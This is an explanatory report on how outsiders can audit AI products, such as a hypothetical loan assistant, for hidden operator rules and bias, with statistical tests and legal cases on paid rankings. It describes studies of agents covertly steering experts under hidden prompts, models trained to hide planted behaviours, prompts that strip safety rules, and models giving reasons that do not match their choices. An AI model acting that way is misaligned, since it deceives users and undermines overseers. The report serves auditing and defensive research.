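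Two other results make a deliberate policy less likely. Google's two models behaved quite differently, although a company-wide rule would presumably cover both. Taiwan does not punish such criticism, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. An association between Taiwan and political danger could produce that result, but a rule to respect local speech laws would not.

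Training data can also bias the answers a model does give. The Associated Press describes a separate study, published in Nature in May 2026, in which ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition. The researchers attributed such differences to training text that governments had influenced, but found no evidence that any government had set out to influence chatbots.

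None of this rules out a deliberate choice. The Board suspects that weak differences come from training data and more consistent ones from later training, when companies deliberately shape a model's behaviour. But a company may have rewarded caution about protests without realising that the model would apply it unevenly.

The models' own explanations would have misled an auditor looking for a written rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer against Turkey's president because its policy "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". It then wrote all five flyers that the Board requested against Trump, so it didn't follow the rule it had stated, and that rule may not exist. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five flyers against Xi Jinping, in one case calling itself "a helpful and neutral AI assistant", but also wrote all five against Trump.

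### When only the app is available

Many products offer neither an API nor public weights, but an auditor can still recognise some filters by their effects. If an answer appears on the screen and then vanishes, or stops halfway with an error, something other than the model has probably intervened, because a model can't delete text it has already produced. A screen recording is useful because the final transcript may contain only the replacement message.

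A polite refusal is much harder to interpret. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) treats error codes and canned messages as signs of a filter, and warns that some apparent refusals only mean that the model has no information about the person. But canned wording doesn't prove there is a filter, since R1 produces its stock statements from its weights alone. A successful workaround doesn't prove it either, since Naseh and colleagues found a way of prompting the downloaded R1 that avoided its trained censorship in about 98% of cases.

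ChatGPT could say one of the blocked names again within days, while five others stayed blocked. This suggests that the operator edited a list rather than retrained the model. But an operator can edit a system prompt just as quickly, so timing alone can't show whether a block comes from a prompt or a filter.

An auditor with access only to the app can usually report that the product treated two comparable subjects differently on a given date, but not who or what caused it. That may be enough to challenge an advertisement that promises equal treatment, because the user gets unequal treatment whatever the cause. If the loan assistant keeps recommending Lender A when Lender B is slightly cheaper, "unbiased" is a poor description of it even if nobody wrote a rule favoring Lender A. To accuse the operator of hiding such a rule, the auditor would need the filter's code, the system prompt or the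 training records from the companies that hold them.

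## Testing for a hidden rule from the answers alone

One recommendation for Lender A reveals almost nothing about the loan assistant, because an unbiased assistant would also recommend Lender A some of the time. To detect bias, an auditor has to collect many answers and compare them with the answers the product would give without the suspected rule. A paired test does this by changing one detail of the question, such as a company's name. A model equality test compares the product with a reference model that lacks the rule. Both are black-box tests, so the auditor doesn't need the product's prompt, code or weights. Both can also detect bias that comes from a filter or from training.

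### Changing one name

For a paired test of the loan assistant, the auditor writes each question in two versions. One asks the assistant to choose between Lender A and Lender B. The other replaces Lender A's name with that of Lender C, a similar company with no known tie to the operator. The auditor then proceeds as follows:

1. Write many questions, each with two offers so close that a sensible adviser could choose either.
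2. Give Lender A (or C) the slightly better terms in half of the questions, and list it first in half.
3. Put each version to the assistant in a new conversation, alternating between the two.
4. Record which lender each answer recommends, using a rule written beforehand that also covers answers recommending neither.
5. Compare how often the assistant recommends Lender A with how often it recommends Lender C in the same place.

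The offers have to be close because the hidden rule applies only when they are. If an auditor asked about a 6% loan and a 12% loan, the system would recommend the cheaper one regardless of the names attached, and the auditor would wrongly clear the operator.

The second step keeps the auditor from mistaking better terms or a better position for favouritism. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) shows how strongly presentation can affect a choice. Its AI agents chose between two products on a screen, in trials balanced so that any preference for one product cancelled out. Without a nudge, they chose the target product about half the time. When the page preselected the target, the share rose to 92% for agents that didn't reason first and 86% for those that reasoned at length. A sign of social approval raised it to 96% and 98%, respectively. If a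 cue like that appeared in only one version of the loan question, it would obscure any effect of the name.

The test also requires an assistant that accepts offers typed in by the user. If the assistant looks up all the rates itself, the auditor can only search for real offers that happen to be close. Real lenders differ in fees, reputation and lending criteria as well as in name.

If the assistant recommends Lender A more often than Lender C, the name affects the recommendation. The reason may be the operator's instruction or praise for Lender A in the model's training data. The auditor can investigate by putting the same questions to a reference model or to models from other companies. If they favour Lender A just as strongly, the auditor doesn't need to assume a hidden rule.

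### How many answers a paired test needs

Suppose the assistant recommends Lender C in 50% of its answers, and the hidden rule raises the figure for Lender A to 65%. The number of answers the auditor needs for each version is approximately

n = (z<sub>1−α/2</sub> + z<sub>1−β</sub>)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)²

Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two shares, 0.50 and 0.65. The significance level α is the risk of a false alarm when the name makes no difference, and 1 − β is the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. At the usual 5% level and 80% power, the two z values, which come from the normal distribution, are 1.96 and 0.84. The formula then gives

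n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.15² ≈ 167

The auditor therefore needs about 170 answers per version, or 340 in all, which one person could collect by hand in a few days.

Smaller effects require many more answers to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the shares. To detect a rise from 50% to 55%, the auditor would need about 1,560 answers per version. Including questions to which the rule doesn't apply can raise the number further. If only one question in ten involves close offers, the 15-point effect shrinks to 1.5 points overall, and the auditor needs about 17,400 answers per version. An auditor who suspects a particular rule can avoid most of this work by asking only about situations in which it would apply.

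The formula assumes that the answers are independent. If the auditor asks 17 questions ten times each, the ten answers to one question will tend to agree, so the 170 answers will contain less information than answers to 170 different questions. With m answers per question and a correlation ρ between them, n answers are equivalent to n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For a correlation of 0.3, the 170 answers are equivalent to about 46. Writing more questions is therefore better than repeating a few.

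Comparing the product's preference with a reference model's also takes more data. The auditor has four groups of answers and tests whether the gap between Lenders A and C is larger in the product than in the reference model. To detect a 15-point difference between the gaps, the auditor needs about 340 answers in each group. If the reference model runs on the auditor's own computer, the auditor can easily collect many more answers from it, and the number needed from the product falls back towards 170 per version.

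An auditor who tests 20 lenders at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if the assistant favours none of them. The auditor should name the suspected lender before testing, or use a first round of tests to choose one and then test that lender again with new questions.

### Comparing all the answers with a reference model

A paired test works only if the auditor can guess which detail matters. A model equality test needs no such guess because it checks whether the product's answers come from the same distribution as the reference model's, and any difference counts.

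Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, developed a version that needs only one answer from the product for each prompt. They designed it to catch companies that advertise an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) but secretly serve something else.

For each prompt, the auditor collects one answer from the product and 100 from the reference model, and scores each answer by how unusual its wording is. At each point in an answer, the reference model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that appear. An answer that uses the top-ranked token at every point scores 0, and less expected wording scores higher.

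The auditor then finds where the product's answer falls among the reference answers. For prompt i, the rank statistic is

r<sub>i</sub> = (1/m) × [L<sub>i</sub> + U<sub>i</sub> × T<sub>i</sub>]

Here m is the number of reference answers, L<sub>i</sub> is the number that score lower than the product's answer, and T<sub>i</sub> is the number that have the same score. U<sub>i</sub> is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the product's answer scores higher than 97 of the 100 reference answers and ties with none, r<sub>i</sub> is 0.97.

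If the product and the reference model are the same, the product's answer is just one more draw from the same distribution, and r<sub>i</sub> is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over many prompts, the values should spread out evenly. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ<sub>i</sub> [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r<sub>(i)</sub>]²

Here n is the number of prompts, and r<sub>(1)</sub> to r<sub>(n)</sub> are the values in ascending order. For 100 values spaced evenly over the whole range, ω² is about 0.0008. If the product's wording is consistently unusual, so that the values spread evenly over only the upper half of the range, ω² is about 8.3. At the 5% level, the auditor concludes that the two systems differ if ω² exceeds roughly 0.46.

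For this test, the auditor needs a faithful copy of the model, with access to its token probabilities, and must run it with the same settings as the product, including how much randomness it uses in choosing words. The score must also be sensitive to whatever the hidden change does. Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. Each test took 100 answers from the service and 10,000 from the local copy, all cut off at 30 tokens.

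In one experiment, the researchers gave two small open-weight models one of three hidden system prompts designed to make a model abandon its safety rules. They varied the share of requests that the prompt affected, from none to all, and averaged the probability of detection over this range. The average was between 0.86 and 0.90 for all six combinations of model and prompt. An average that high means the test almost always succeeded unless the prompt affected only a small share of the requests, but it isn't a detection rate for any one product.

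The test did worse when the hidden change was subtle, as when the researchers replaced models with compressed copies that store each weight less precisely. For 4-bit copies, the same average was between 0.39 and 0.64. For 8-bit copies, which stay closer to the original, it was between 0.05 and 0.13, barely above the false-alarm rate.

Harmless differences can also cause false alarms. When the researchers ran the same model on a different type of graphics chip, the test reported a difference in 6% to 9% of trials, slightly more than the intended 5%. An older test that compares text character by character flagged one commercial service in every trial. The service was omitting a space at the start of its answers, and when the researchers put the space back, the test flagged it in 21% of trials.

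The loan assistant would probably be harder to catch than these experiments suggest. A prompt to abandon safety rules probably changes the tone of almost everything a model writes, while the line about Lender A changes only some answers about loans. The auditor would have to ask about closely matched offers and allow answers longer than 30 tokens, since a shorter answer might end before the assistant named a lender.

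Choosing the reference model is also difficult. Almost every product has a system prompt, and even a harmless instruction to answer briefly would make its answers differ from the bare model's. Zhu and colleagues' test would correctly detect this difference, but the auditor would learn nothing about Lender A. The best reference for the loan assistant is a copy with the operator's whole prompt except the disputed line, and an outsider can build that copy only after recovering the prompt. A model equality test is therefore more useful for checking an operator's published prompt than for investigating a product about which nothing is known.

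### False alarms when hidden rules are rare

Most of the products flagged by a fairly accurate test may still have no hidden rule. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 products, 10 of which have a hidden rule favouring one company. A test with 90% sensitivity detects 9 of the 10. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags about 50 of the other 990. Only 9 of the roughly 59 flagged products have a hidden rule.

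Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) apply the general formula to AI audits in *Unknown Unknowns*. If π is the share of products with a hidden rule, TPR the sensitivity and FPR the false-positive rate, the share of flagged products that are guilty is

Precision = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

In this example, the share of flagged products that actually have a hidden rule is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. This figure depends heavily on how common hidden rules are among all products, which nobody knows. If 10% of products had them, two-thirds of the flagged products would have one. A regulator would therefore do better to start with products whose companies have a reason to cheat, such as comparison services that earn commission, than to test products at random.

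Requiring stronger evidence also reduces false alarms. Testing at the 0.1% level instead of the 5% level lowers the expected number among the 990 innocent products from about 50 to one. In a paired test with 90% power, the auditor needs only about twice as many answers to do this, about 440 per version instead of 220.

That calculation covers only false alarms due to chance. If a model favors Lender A because of the lender's reputation on the web, a larger test will give stronger evidence of that preference even though the operator added no hidden rule. A second test with new questions has the same limitation. A regulator can still use either test to decide which companies should hand over their prompts and contracts.

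### Three trials with planted rules

Researchers must know which systems contain a hidden rule to measure these error rates, so they plant the rules themselves. Three trials from 2026 did this in very different ways.

Srivastav and colleagues planted hidden rules much as an operator would. They left the weights of two small open models unchanged and used instructions and routing software to produce ten kinds of manipulation, including commercial and political, when a question touched on a chosen subject. They wrote 400 prompts for each kind, half of which triggered it. Other language models then judged the answers one at a time. The researchers gave the judges a description of the kind of manipulation to look for in one condition, and asked them about manipulation in general in the other.

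| Judge | False alarms, specific instructions | Missed, specific instructions | False alarms, general instructions | Missed, general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 18% | 10% | 27% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% |

The judges did reasonably well when they had a specific suspicion to check, and much worse without one. Giving them definitions of all ten kinds of manipulation helped only partly. If 1% of answers were manipulative, only one in 25 answers flagged by GPT-4.1 with general instructions would actually be manipulative. These judges are older than today's best models, but the newest, GPT-5.4, was no better overall than GPT-4.1. It raised fewer false alarms but missed more manipulation.

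This trial comes closest to the loan assistant in how the researchers planted the rule, but they deliberately made the manipulation much easier to see, to give the judges a favourable test. A judge who reads a single answer recommending Lender A for its flexible repayment terms has no reason to flag it. A paired test would suit the loan assistant better, because it can detect a tilt even if each answer looks reasonable on its own.

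Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, instead trained hidden behaviours into the weights of Llama 3.3 70B. Each copy of the model got one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. Combining two ways of training the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to reveal it gave 56 models. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model without being told what to look for, then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

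Using ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by feeding the model many pieces of raw text without the usual chat format, which someone testing a commercial chatbot usually can't do. The 35.5% figure is therefore the better guide to a black-box test of a product, though it is still somewhat high because the investigator could write its own system prompts.

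The averages combine very different results for different behaviours. With ordinary chat, the investigator found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. It rarely found the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers, because the model behaved normally with everyone else.

All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. A successful run could also include nine wrong guesses. The researchers had trained these models to hide their behaviour, which makes them harder to audit than a product with an ordinary instruction from its operator. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is also a small model from 2025, and a current one would probably find more.

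The third trial included clean models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, then made three flawed copies of each, for a total of 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones. A flawed copy might underestimate the risk for one group of patients, reverse the effect of a known risk factor, or add a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times without knowing which were flawed. It could only submit data for invented patients and read the predictions.

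The test detected the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the researchers treated the 72 runs as 24 independent observations, which gives an uncertainty range of 80% to 99%. The only flaw the test missed was the smallest reversal.

The runs also produced many false alarms. On the clean models, 21 of 24 runs listed at least one problem, so a regulator who treated every listed problem as a violation would accuse almost everybody. Across all the models, a program could check 1,089 of the reports, and 60% of those failed a test that the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to pass, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model at all.

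The runs that found the planted flaw nearly always listed it first. This helps a reader who already knows that a model is flawed, but it doesn't help tell flawed models from clean ones, because the lists for clean models had a first item too. A purpose-written program found all 24 flaws, and none of its reports failed the check. However, its programmers knew the three kinds of flaw, and it used much the same measures as the check. The AI's instructions also named the three kinds of problem to report, so the trial doesn't show how well the AI would find an unexpected rule.

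A flaw that affects one group of patients is structured much like a rule that applies only to close offers. The researchers also added each flaw outside the original model, as an operator might add a filter. But a prediction model returns exactly the same number each time, so GPT-6 Astra didn't have to separate the flaw from random variation in wording. Most of the flaws were also larger than the loan rule. They shifted the log-odds by 1.0 or more, and a shift of 1.0 would raise a 50% chance to 73%. The loan rule raises 50% to 65%, a shift of 0.62.

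Liu and Yang recommend using such an auditor to propose problems and a program to check each one before a person reads it. The same approach would suit the loan assistant. An AI investigator could ask it a wide range of questions and suggest which lenders seem to get special treatment, and a paired test with new questions could then check each suggestion.

### What experts noticed

An experiment by Anthropic suggests that even expert users can't recognise a tilted recommendation, which would limit how far regulators can rely on complaints instead of statistics. According to the company's paper, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter.

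In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to evaluate an advisory programme for farms and recommend whether to expand or discontinue it. The specialists worked with Anthropic's agent Claude Code for about an hour and had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. For example, they had to choose whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, as Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

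For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and a hidden system prompt told the agent to make the best honest case for that option. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A given option was therefore chosen 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

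A coin flip also decided which final recommendation the agent favoured. This had a smaller effect, of 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But the four earlier decisions largely determined the outcome. The researchers could predict 82% of the final recommendations from the agent's positions on those decisions alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. They did not plan this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%. An operator could apparently influence a conclusion without arguing for it, by biasing the decisions that lead to it.

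According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), none of the specialists suspected that the agent's positions had been set in advance. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

The agent told no lies, and an auditor reading a single transcript would have found a competent argument for a reasonable choice. The researchers could measure the agent's influence only by assigning its positions at random and comparing the two groups, which is the same logic as a paired test. A lack of complaints about the loan assistant would therefore be poor evidence that it is unbiased.

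The experiment covered only one task, with artificial data, and the participants knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The 86% figure may be too high for people working in their own field, who are more likely to begin with an opinion. But participants who had already taken a position still switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

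People can also fail to notice when advice is plainly worse for them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a trial by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 participants consulted an AI about financial or emotional decisions. Some of the AI advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, and in the financial scenarios they shifted preferences towards such options by up to 38 percentage points. Even so, 87% of participants called one version of these advisers helpful, and 79% said the same of another version that used established persuasion tactics.

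### References, moving targets and personal answers

Most commercial products run on models whose weights are not public, so an auditor can't run Zhu and colleagues' test on them. The nearest substitute is usually the same model accessed through the developer's API, but the developer may add its own instructions there, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

If a product's answers match the reference model's, the operator has probably added nothing that affects the questions in the test. The answers may still favour one side if the model itself does. When Anthropic's researchers gave their agent no position to defend, it still chose the same five options in 91% of runs, KIberblick reports.

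Products also change while the auditor is testing them. If the auditor asks all the questions about Lender A on Monday and all those about Lender C on Friday, an update on Wednesday could look like favouritism. Alternating between the two versions of the question, as in the steps above, spreads the effect of any update over both. Recording the time of each answer, and the model version if the product displays it, also helps.

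Personalised answers cause a different problem, because two people can ask the same question and get different recommendations for good reasons. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) measured how strongly an AI agent's memory affects the sources it cites. When the memory named a preferred left-leaning or centrist publisher, the chance that the publisher appeared among the first three citations rose by 33 percentage points. For right-leaning publishers it rose by 39 points, and for GPT-6 Astra it went from 24% to 78%. An auditor who has often praised Lender A to the assistant may therefore find a preference for Lender A that did not come from any operator.

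Using a new account with the memory switched off avoids this, but the test then covers only how the assistant treats users it knows nothing about. It would miss a rule that applies only to borrowers with poor credit. The auditor can invent several kinds of borrower and test each one, but five profiles would take 1,700 answers instead of 340. A service may also recognise testers and treat them differently from ordinary users, so even a careful test can give the wrong answer.

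Asking the product to explain its answers doesn't solve these problems. Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan made this argument in *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem* (2020), using the example of a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for a discriminatory reason but blames their shoes. A rejected guest can't disprove the explanation, because the club might really have a rule about shoes. Similarly, a remote service can decide on forbidden grounds, then give an explanation that fits the decision and mentions only acceptable ones. Le Merrer and Trédan showed that a user can't detect this from a single explanation. Comparing several explanations might reveal a contradiction, but they found that in practice a user is unlikely to come across one by chance.

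An auditor who controls the questions can test the assistant's stated reasons by swapping the lenders' terms. If the loan assistant recommends Lender A for its flexible repayment terms, the auditor can give those terms to Lender B, give Lender B's lower rate to Lender A, and ask again. An assistant that now recommends Lender A for its lower rate may be choosing the lender first and the reason afterwards. One reversal could be an accident, since the offers are close and the wording of the answers varies. If it happens much more often with Lender A than with Lender C, the operator will find it hard to argue that the stated reasons are the real ones.

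## Claims that payment does not affect the answer: LendEDU, Trivago and ChatGPT's advertisements

A paired test can show that the loan assistant favours Lender A, but not that Lender A pays for it. Regulators in the US and Australia have had to show such payments in cases against two comparison websites, LendEDU and Trivago. Neither case involved a chatbot, but both companies gave consumers the impression of an objective comparison while payments influenced the order of results. A case against an AI product would need the same kind of evidence that regulators used against them.

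### LendEDU's paid rankings

LendEDU is an American website that compares student loans and other financial products. According to the FTC's *LendEDU; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2020), the site described its rate tables, star ratings and rankings as "objective", "honest", "accurate" and "unbiased". It also told consumers that payments from advertisers did not affect the information on the site. In February 2020 the FTC alleged that lenders could buy higher rankings, more stars and better places in the tables, and that LendEDU added or removed companies based on what they paid.

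LendEDU's own emails and contracts were the main evidence against it. *FTC Finalizes Settlement in LendEDU Case Related to Deceptive Rankings and Fake Reviews*, an article on a debt-advice site, quotes the FTC's complaint at length. When one lender slipped from first place to third, LendEDU's chief executive asked it for $9.50 per click to return to the top, and they settled on $8.50. LendEDU later asked the same lender for $16 to stay first and got $15. Another executive wrote in an email that LendEDU wanted to keep the lender first but needed "to justify the move from a business perspective".

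A second lender agreed to pay $16 per click for third place, and its contract guaranteed a rank "[n]o lower than position 3". That guarantee is hard to reconcile with an objective ranking, because it applied even if competitors began offering better loans. A third lender had ranked second for several months. When it refused to pay more, LendEDU moved it down to fifth or lower.

An outsider who saved the rankings every week could have recorded that fall, but couldn't have told from the rankings whether LendEDU had simply found three better loans. The reason was in the emails. When the FTC announced the case, its head of consumer protection said that LendEDU "sold its rankings to the highest bidder". That is a fair summary, although the emails describe negotiations over price more than competitive bidding.

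The FTC also alleged that LendEDU's employees, their relatives and other associates wrote or made up 111 of the company's 126 Trustpilot reviews (88%). Investigators found that only 11 of the reviewers' email addresses matched those that consumers had entered on LendEDU's site.

LendEDU settled without admitting or denying the allegations (Garrett, 2020, *Lender Ranking Website Accused By FTC Of Misleading Rankings*), so it never put a defence to a court. After learning of the investigation, it had added a notice suggesting that payments might affect its ratings. The FTC did not consider this sufficient, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *New FTC Settlement Targets Fake Ratings and Reviews*.

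LendEDU and three of its executives had to pay $350,000. For 20 years, the order bars them from misrepresenting how objective their rankings are and requires them to disclose how payment influences what they publish. LendEDU may still sell positions if it tells consumers that it does.

### How Trivago chose a hotel offer

Trivago, a hotel comparison site based in Düsseldorf, collects offers from booking sites such as Expedia. It is free for users, and booking sites pay it a fee whenever someone clicks on their offers. For each hotel, Trivago displayed one offer in large green type, up to three others in smaller type, and the rest behind a "More Deals" button.

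Trivago's Australian television advertisements promised to find "your ideal hotel for the best price", and one of them aired 10,933 times in nine months. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Trivago in August 2018. In the Federal Court of Australia's judgment, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), Justice Moshinsky explained how the site chose the offer it displayed in green.

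Trivago's algorithm gave every offer a composite score, and the offer with the highest score appeared in the green position. The two most important inputs were the price of the room and the booking site's bid, which was the amount it agreed to pay per click. Trivago adjusted the bid with a "priority modifier", which it said was linked to the quality of the booking site's web page. The score did not account for extras such as free breakfast or free cancellation. A filter also removed any offer whose bid fell below Trivago's minimum, so the cheapest offer might not appear anywhere on the site.

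Suppose one booking site offers a room for A$200 and bids A$1 per click, while another offers it for A$203 and bids A$3. The algorithm could give the second site the green position, although a traveller looking for the best price would want the first.

Trivago told booking sites that a higher bid made a prominent position more likely, and LendEDU told lenders that they could pay for placement. Both companies concealed these rules only from consumers, so their sales material and paying customers were possible sources of evidence.

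### What the experts found in Trivago's data

Two experts, Victor Bajanov for the ACCC and the Harvard computer scientist David Parkes for Trivago, analysed data that Trivago supplied for three dates and four Australian cities. The data included the bids and the offers that the filter had removed. Both experts also had descriptions of the algorithm, and Parkes had the exact weights that Trivago used.

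They agreed on the main figures. In 66.8% of hotel listings, the green offer was more expensive than at least one other offer. In 95.9% of those cases, the booking site with the green offer had bid more than the site with the cheapest offer.

For many travellers, the price difference behind the first figure was small. The green offer was within 1% of the cheapest price in 63.1% of all listings, so almost half of the dearer offers cost less than 1% extra. But the difference was more than 10% in 11.3% of listings.

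The experts disagreed about how much the bids mattered. Bajanov trained a model to predict which offers had won the green position and measured how much each factor contributed to the prediction. Parkes changed the inputs to Trivago's own formula and measured how often the winner changed.

| Factor | Relative importance in Bajanov's analysis | Relative importance in Parkes's analysis |
|---|---|---|
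| Price of the room | 0.7–1.0% | 45.5–60.0% |
| Bid per click | 52.9–59.2% | 33.8–44.8% |
| Priority modifier | 8.7–18.3% | 4.0–13.3% |

Both analyses were valid, because they addressed different questions. Parkes gave the example of apartments near his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The rents are all about the same, so natural light may seem to determine which apartment somebody chooses, but nobody would visit one that cost far more than the rest. Similarly, booking sites had to offer a competitive price to have a chance at the green position, and the bid often determined which of those sites got it.

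The loan assistant's rule would produce the same disagreement. Among close offers, the lender's name decides the recommendation. But if an expert raised Lender A's rate by three percentage points, the assistant would stop recommending it, and the operator could truthfully say that the rate matters most. An auditor should therefore ask both what decided the actual recommendations and what would change them.

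Moshinsky did not have to choose between the experts, because the bid was a "very significant factor" even in Parkes's analysis. After the ruling, the ACCC's *Trivago misled consumers about hotel room rates* quoted the agency's chair, Rod Sims, as saying that payment was the primary basis for the rankings, which is a stronger claim than the court made.

### Trivago's defence

Trivago admitted that its "best price" advertising had misled some consumers, but contested most of the remaining allegations. It argued that a high bid could indicate a good offer. For example, a booking site might pay more per click for a room with free cancellation because more of the people who clicked would book it. Parkes searched Trivago's live site on three days in 2019 and found 85 listings in which the green offer cost at least 1% more than the cheapest offer displayed. In 87% of these listings, the two offers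 differed in something other than price, and any statistically significant differences favoured the green offer.

Moshinsky was not persuaded, because neither expert knew how booking sites decided what to bid, and Parkes had not estimated what the extras were worth. The live searches also left out every offer that Trivago had filtered out for a low bid, so neither the experts nor an outside auditor could have used them to establish that the green offer was better than the cheapest one Trivago had received.

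Trivago also pointed to its disclosures. From January 2018, users who moved the cursor over an information button could read that the ranking "also reflects the compensation paid by the booking site". Moshinsky called such explanations "opaque". Users might never see the text, and it didn't make clear that Trivago received the money or how much the bids affected the ranking.

From December 2017, the "More Deals" button displayed the lowest available price, but in much smaller type than the green offer. That wasn't enough, as Trivago's reply to a compulsory request from the ACCC helped to show. In the 13 months to 3 January 2018, users clicked on a green offer in about 20.0 million sessions and opened the full list of deals in only 4.7 million. In an internal email, a Trivago employee wrote that changing fonts or colours "has a significant impact on user behaviour". Trivago called no employees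 as witnesses at the trial.

The ruling also covered a claim of neutrality that Trivago had made mostly by implication. Moshinsky found that Trivago's advertising and website had led consumers to expect an "impartial, objective and transparent price comparison", but he found this only for the period up to 2 July 2018, when the last of the "best price" television advertisements in evidence ended. For the following 14 months, the ACCC relied on later advertising, including the words "impartial comparison", and failed to prove that Trivago had created the same impression.

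Three judges of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed Trivago's appeal in November 2020, calling the original conclusion "substantially correct" (*Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission*, 2020).

### The penalty

The ACCC asked for a penalty of at least A$90 million, and Trivago argued for no more than A$15 million. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), Moshinsky set the penalty at A$44.7 million. He also barred Trivago for five years from presenting the green offer as the cheapest or most attractive when it wasn't.

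Between December 2016 and September 2019, users clicked on green offers about 104 million times, and about 57 million of those clicks were on offers that were not the cheapest for that hotel. Trivago earned at least A$53 million more from these 57 million clicks than it would have if users had chosen the cheapest offers. It argued that the court should look at profit, which at its margin of 3.25% came to about A$1.7 million. Moshinsky considered both revenue and profit relevant.

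Consumers overpaid by an estimated A$37 million, or about A$30 million after cancellations. Even with Trivago's records, an exact figure was impossible, because some booking sites didn't tell Trivago which clicks had led to bookings. At the sites that did, 2.96% of clicks led to a booking. If that rate held everywhere, the 57 million clicks produced about 1.7 million bookings, and consumers overpaid by a little over A$20 on each. Small individual losses, like the loan assistant's $57, can therefore add up to a large case.

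Moshinsky found that Trivago had designed its website and algorithm intentionally, but he made no finding about what its managers knew or intended. A regulator that has the algorithm, the bids and the advertising may not need to prove that the company planned to deceive anyone.

### Why outside testing was not enough

Outsiders did catch Trivago in one misleading practice, which anyone could check because both offers were on the screen. Next to the green offer, Trivago often displayed a much higher price in red, as if both were for the same kind of room. In 2018 a New Zealand consumer group found that only 13% of these comparisons were like-for-like, according to Consumer NZ's *Trivago's price tactics breach fair trading laws*. One compared a standard room at $183 with a one-bedroom apartment at $489.

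Trivago's users could not see how payment affected the ranking. A careful user could have discovered that the green offer often wasn't the cheapest, but not what each booking site had bid or which offers Trivago had removed. The 66.8% figure that the ACCC repeated in its public statements came from Trivago's data. In the LendEDU case, the FTC relied on private emails and a contract. In both cases, evidence from inside the company linked the ranking to payment.

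Trivago's algorithm was also easier to analyse than a chatbot would be. It was a formula, so Parkes could change a bid and calculate the new winner. An expert examining the loan assistant would have to run the model many times with and without the line about Lender A, because its answers vary.

### OpenAI's promise about advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI has made a similar promise about ChatGPT, a much more widely used product. It announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026 and then began testing it with users of the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* includes a principle called "answer independence", which begins, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." OpenAI adds that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, and that ads are always clearly labelled and "visually separated from the organic answer".

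In January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, worded the promise differently: "We will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you" (quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*).

OpenAI's wording is broader than Altman's. If OpenAI chose between two new versions of its model by picking the one whose users clicked on more advertisements, Altman's sentence would still be true, because no advertiser would have paid for a particular answer. But advertising would have influenced the answers, contrary to the promise on OpenAI's website. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, but the Model Spec's rule against pursuing the company's revenue would not prevent it, because that rule governs the model's conduct, not how managers choose between models.

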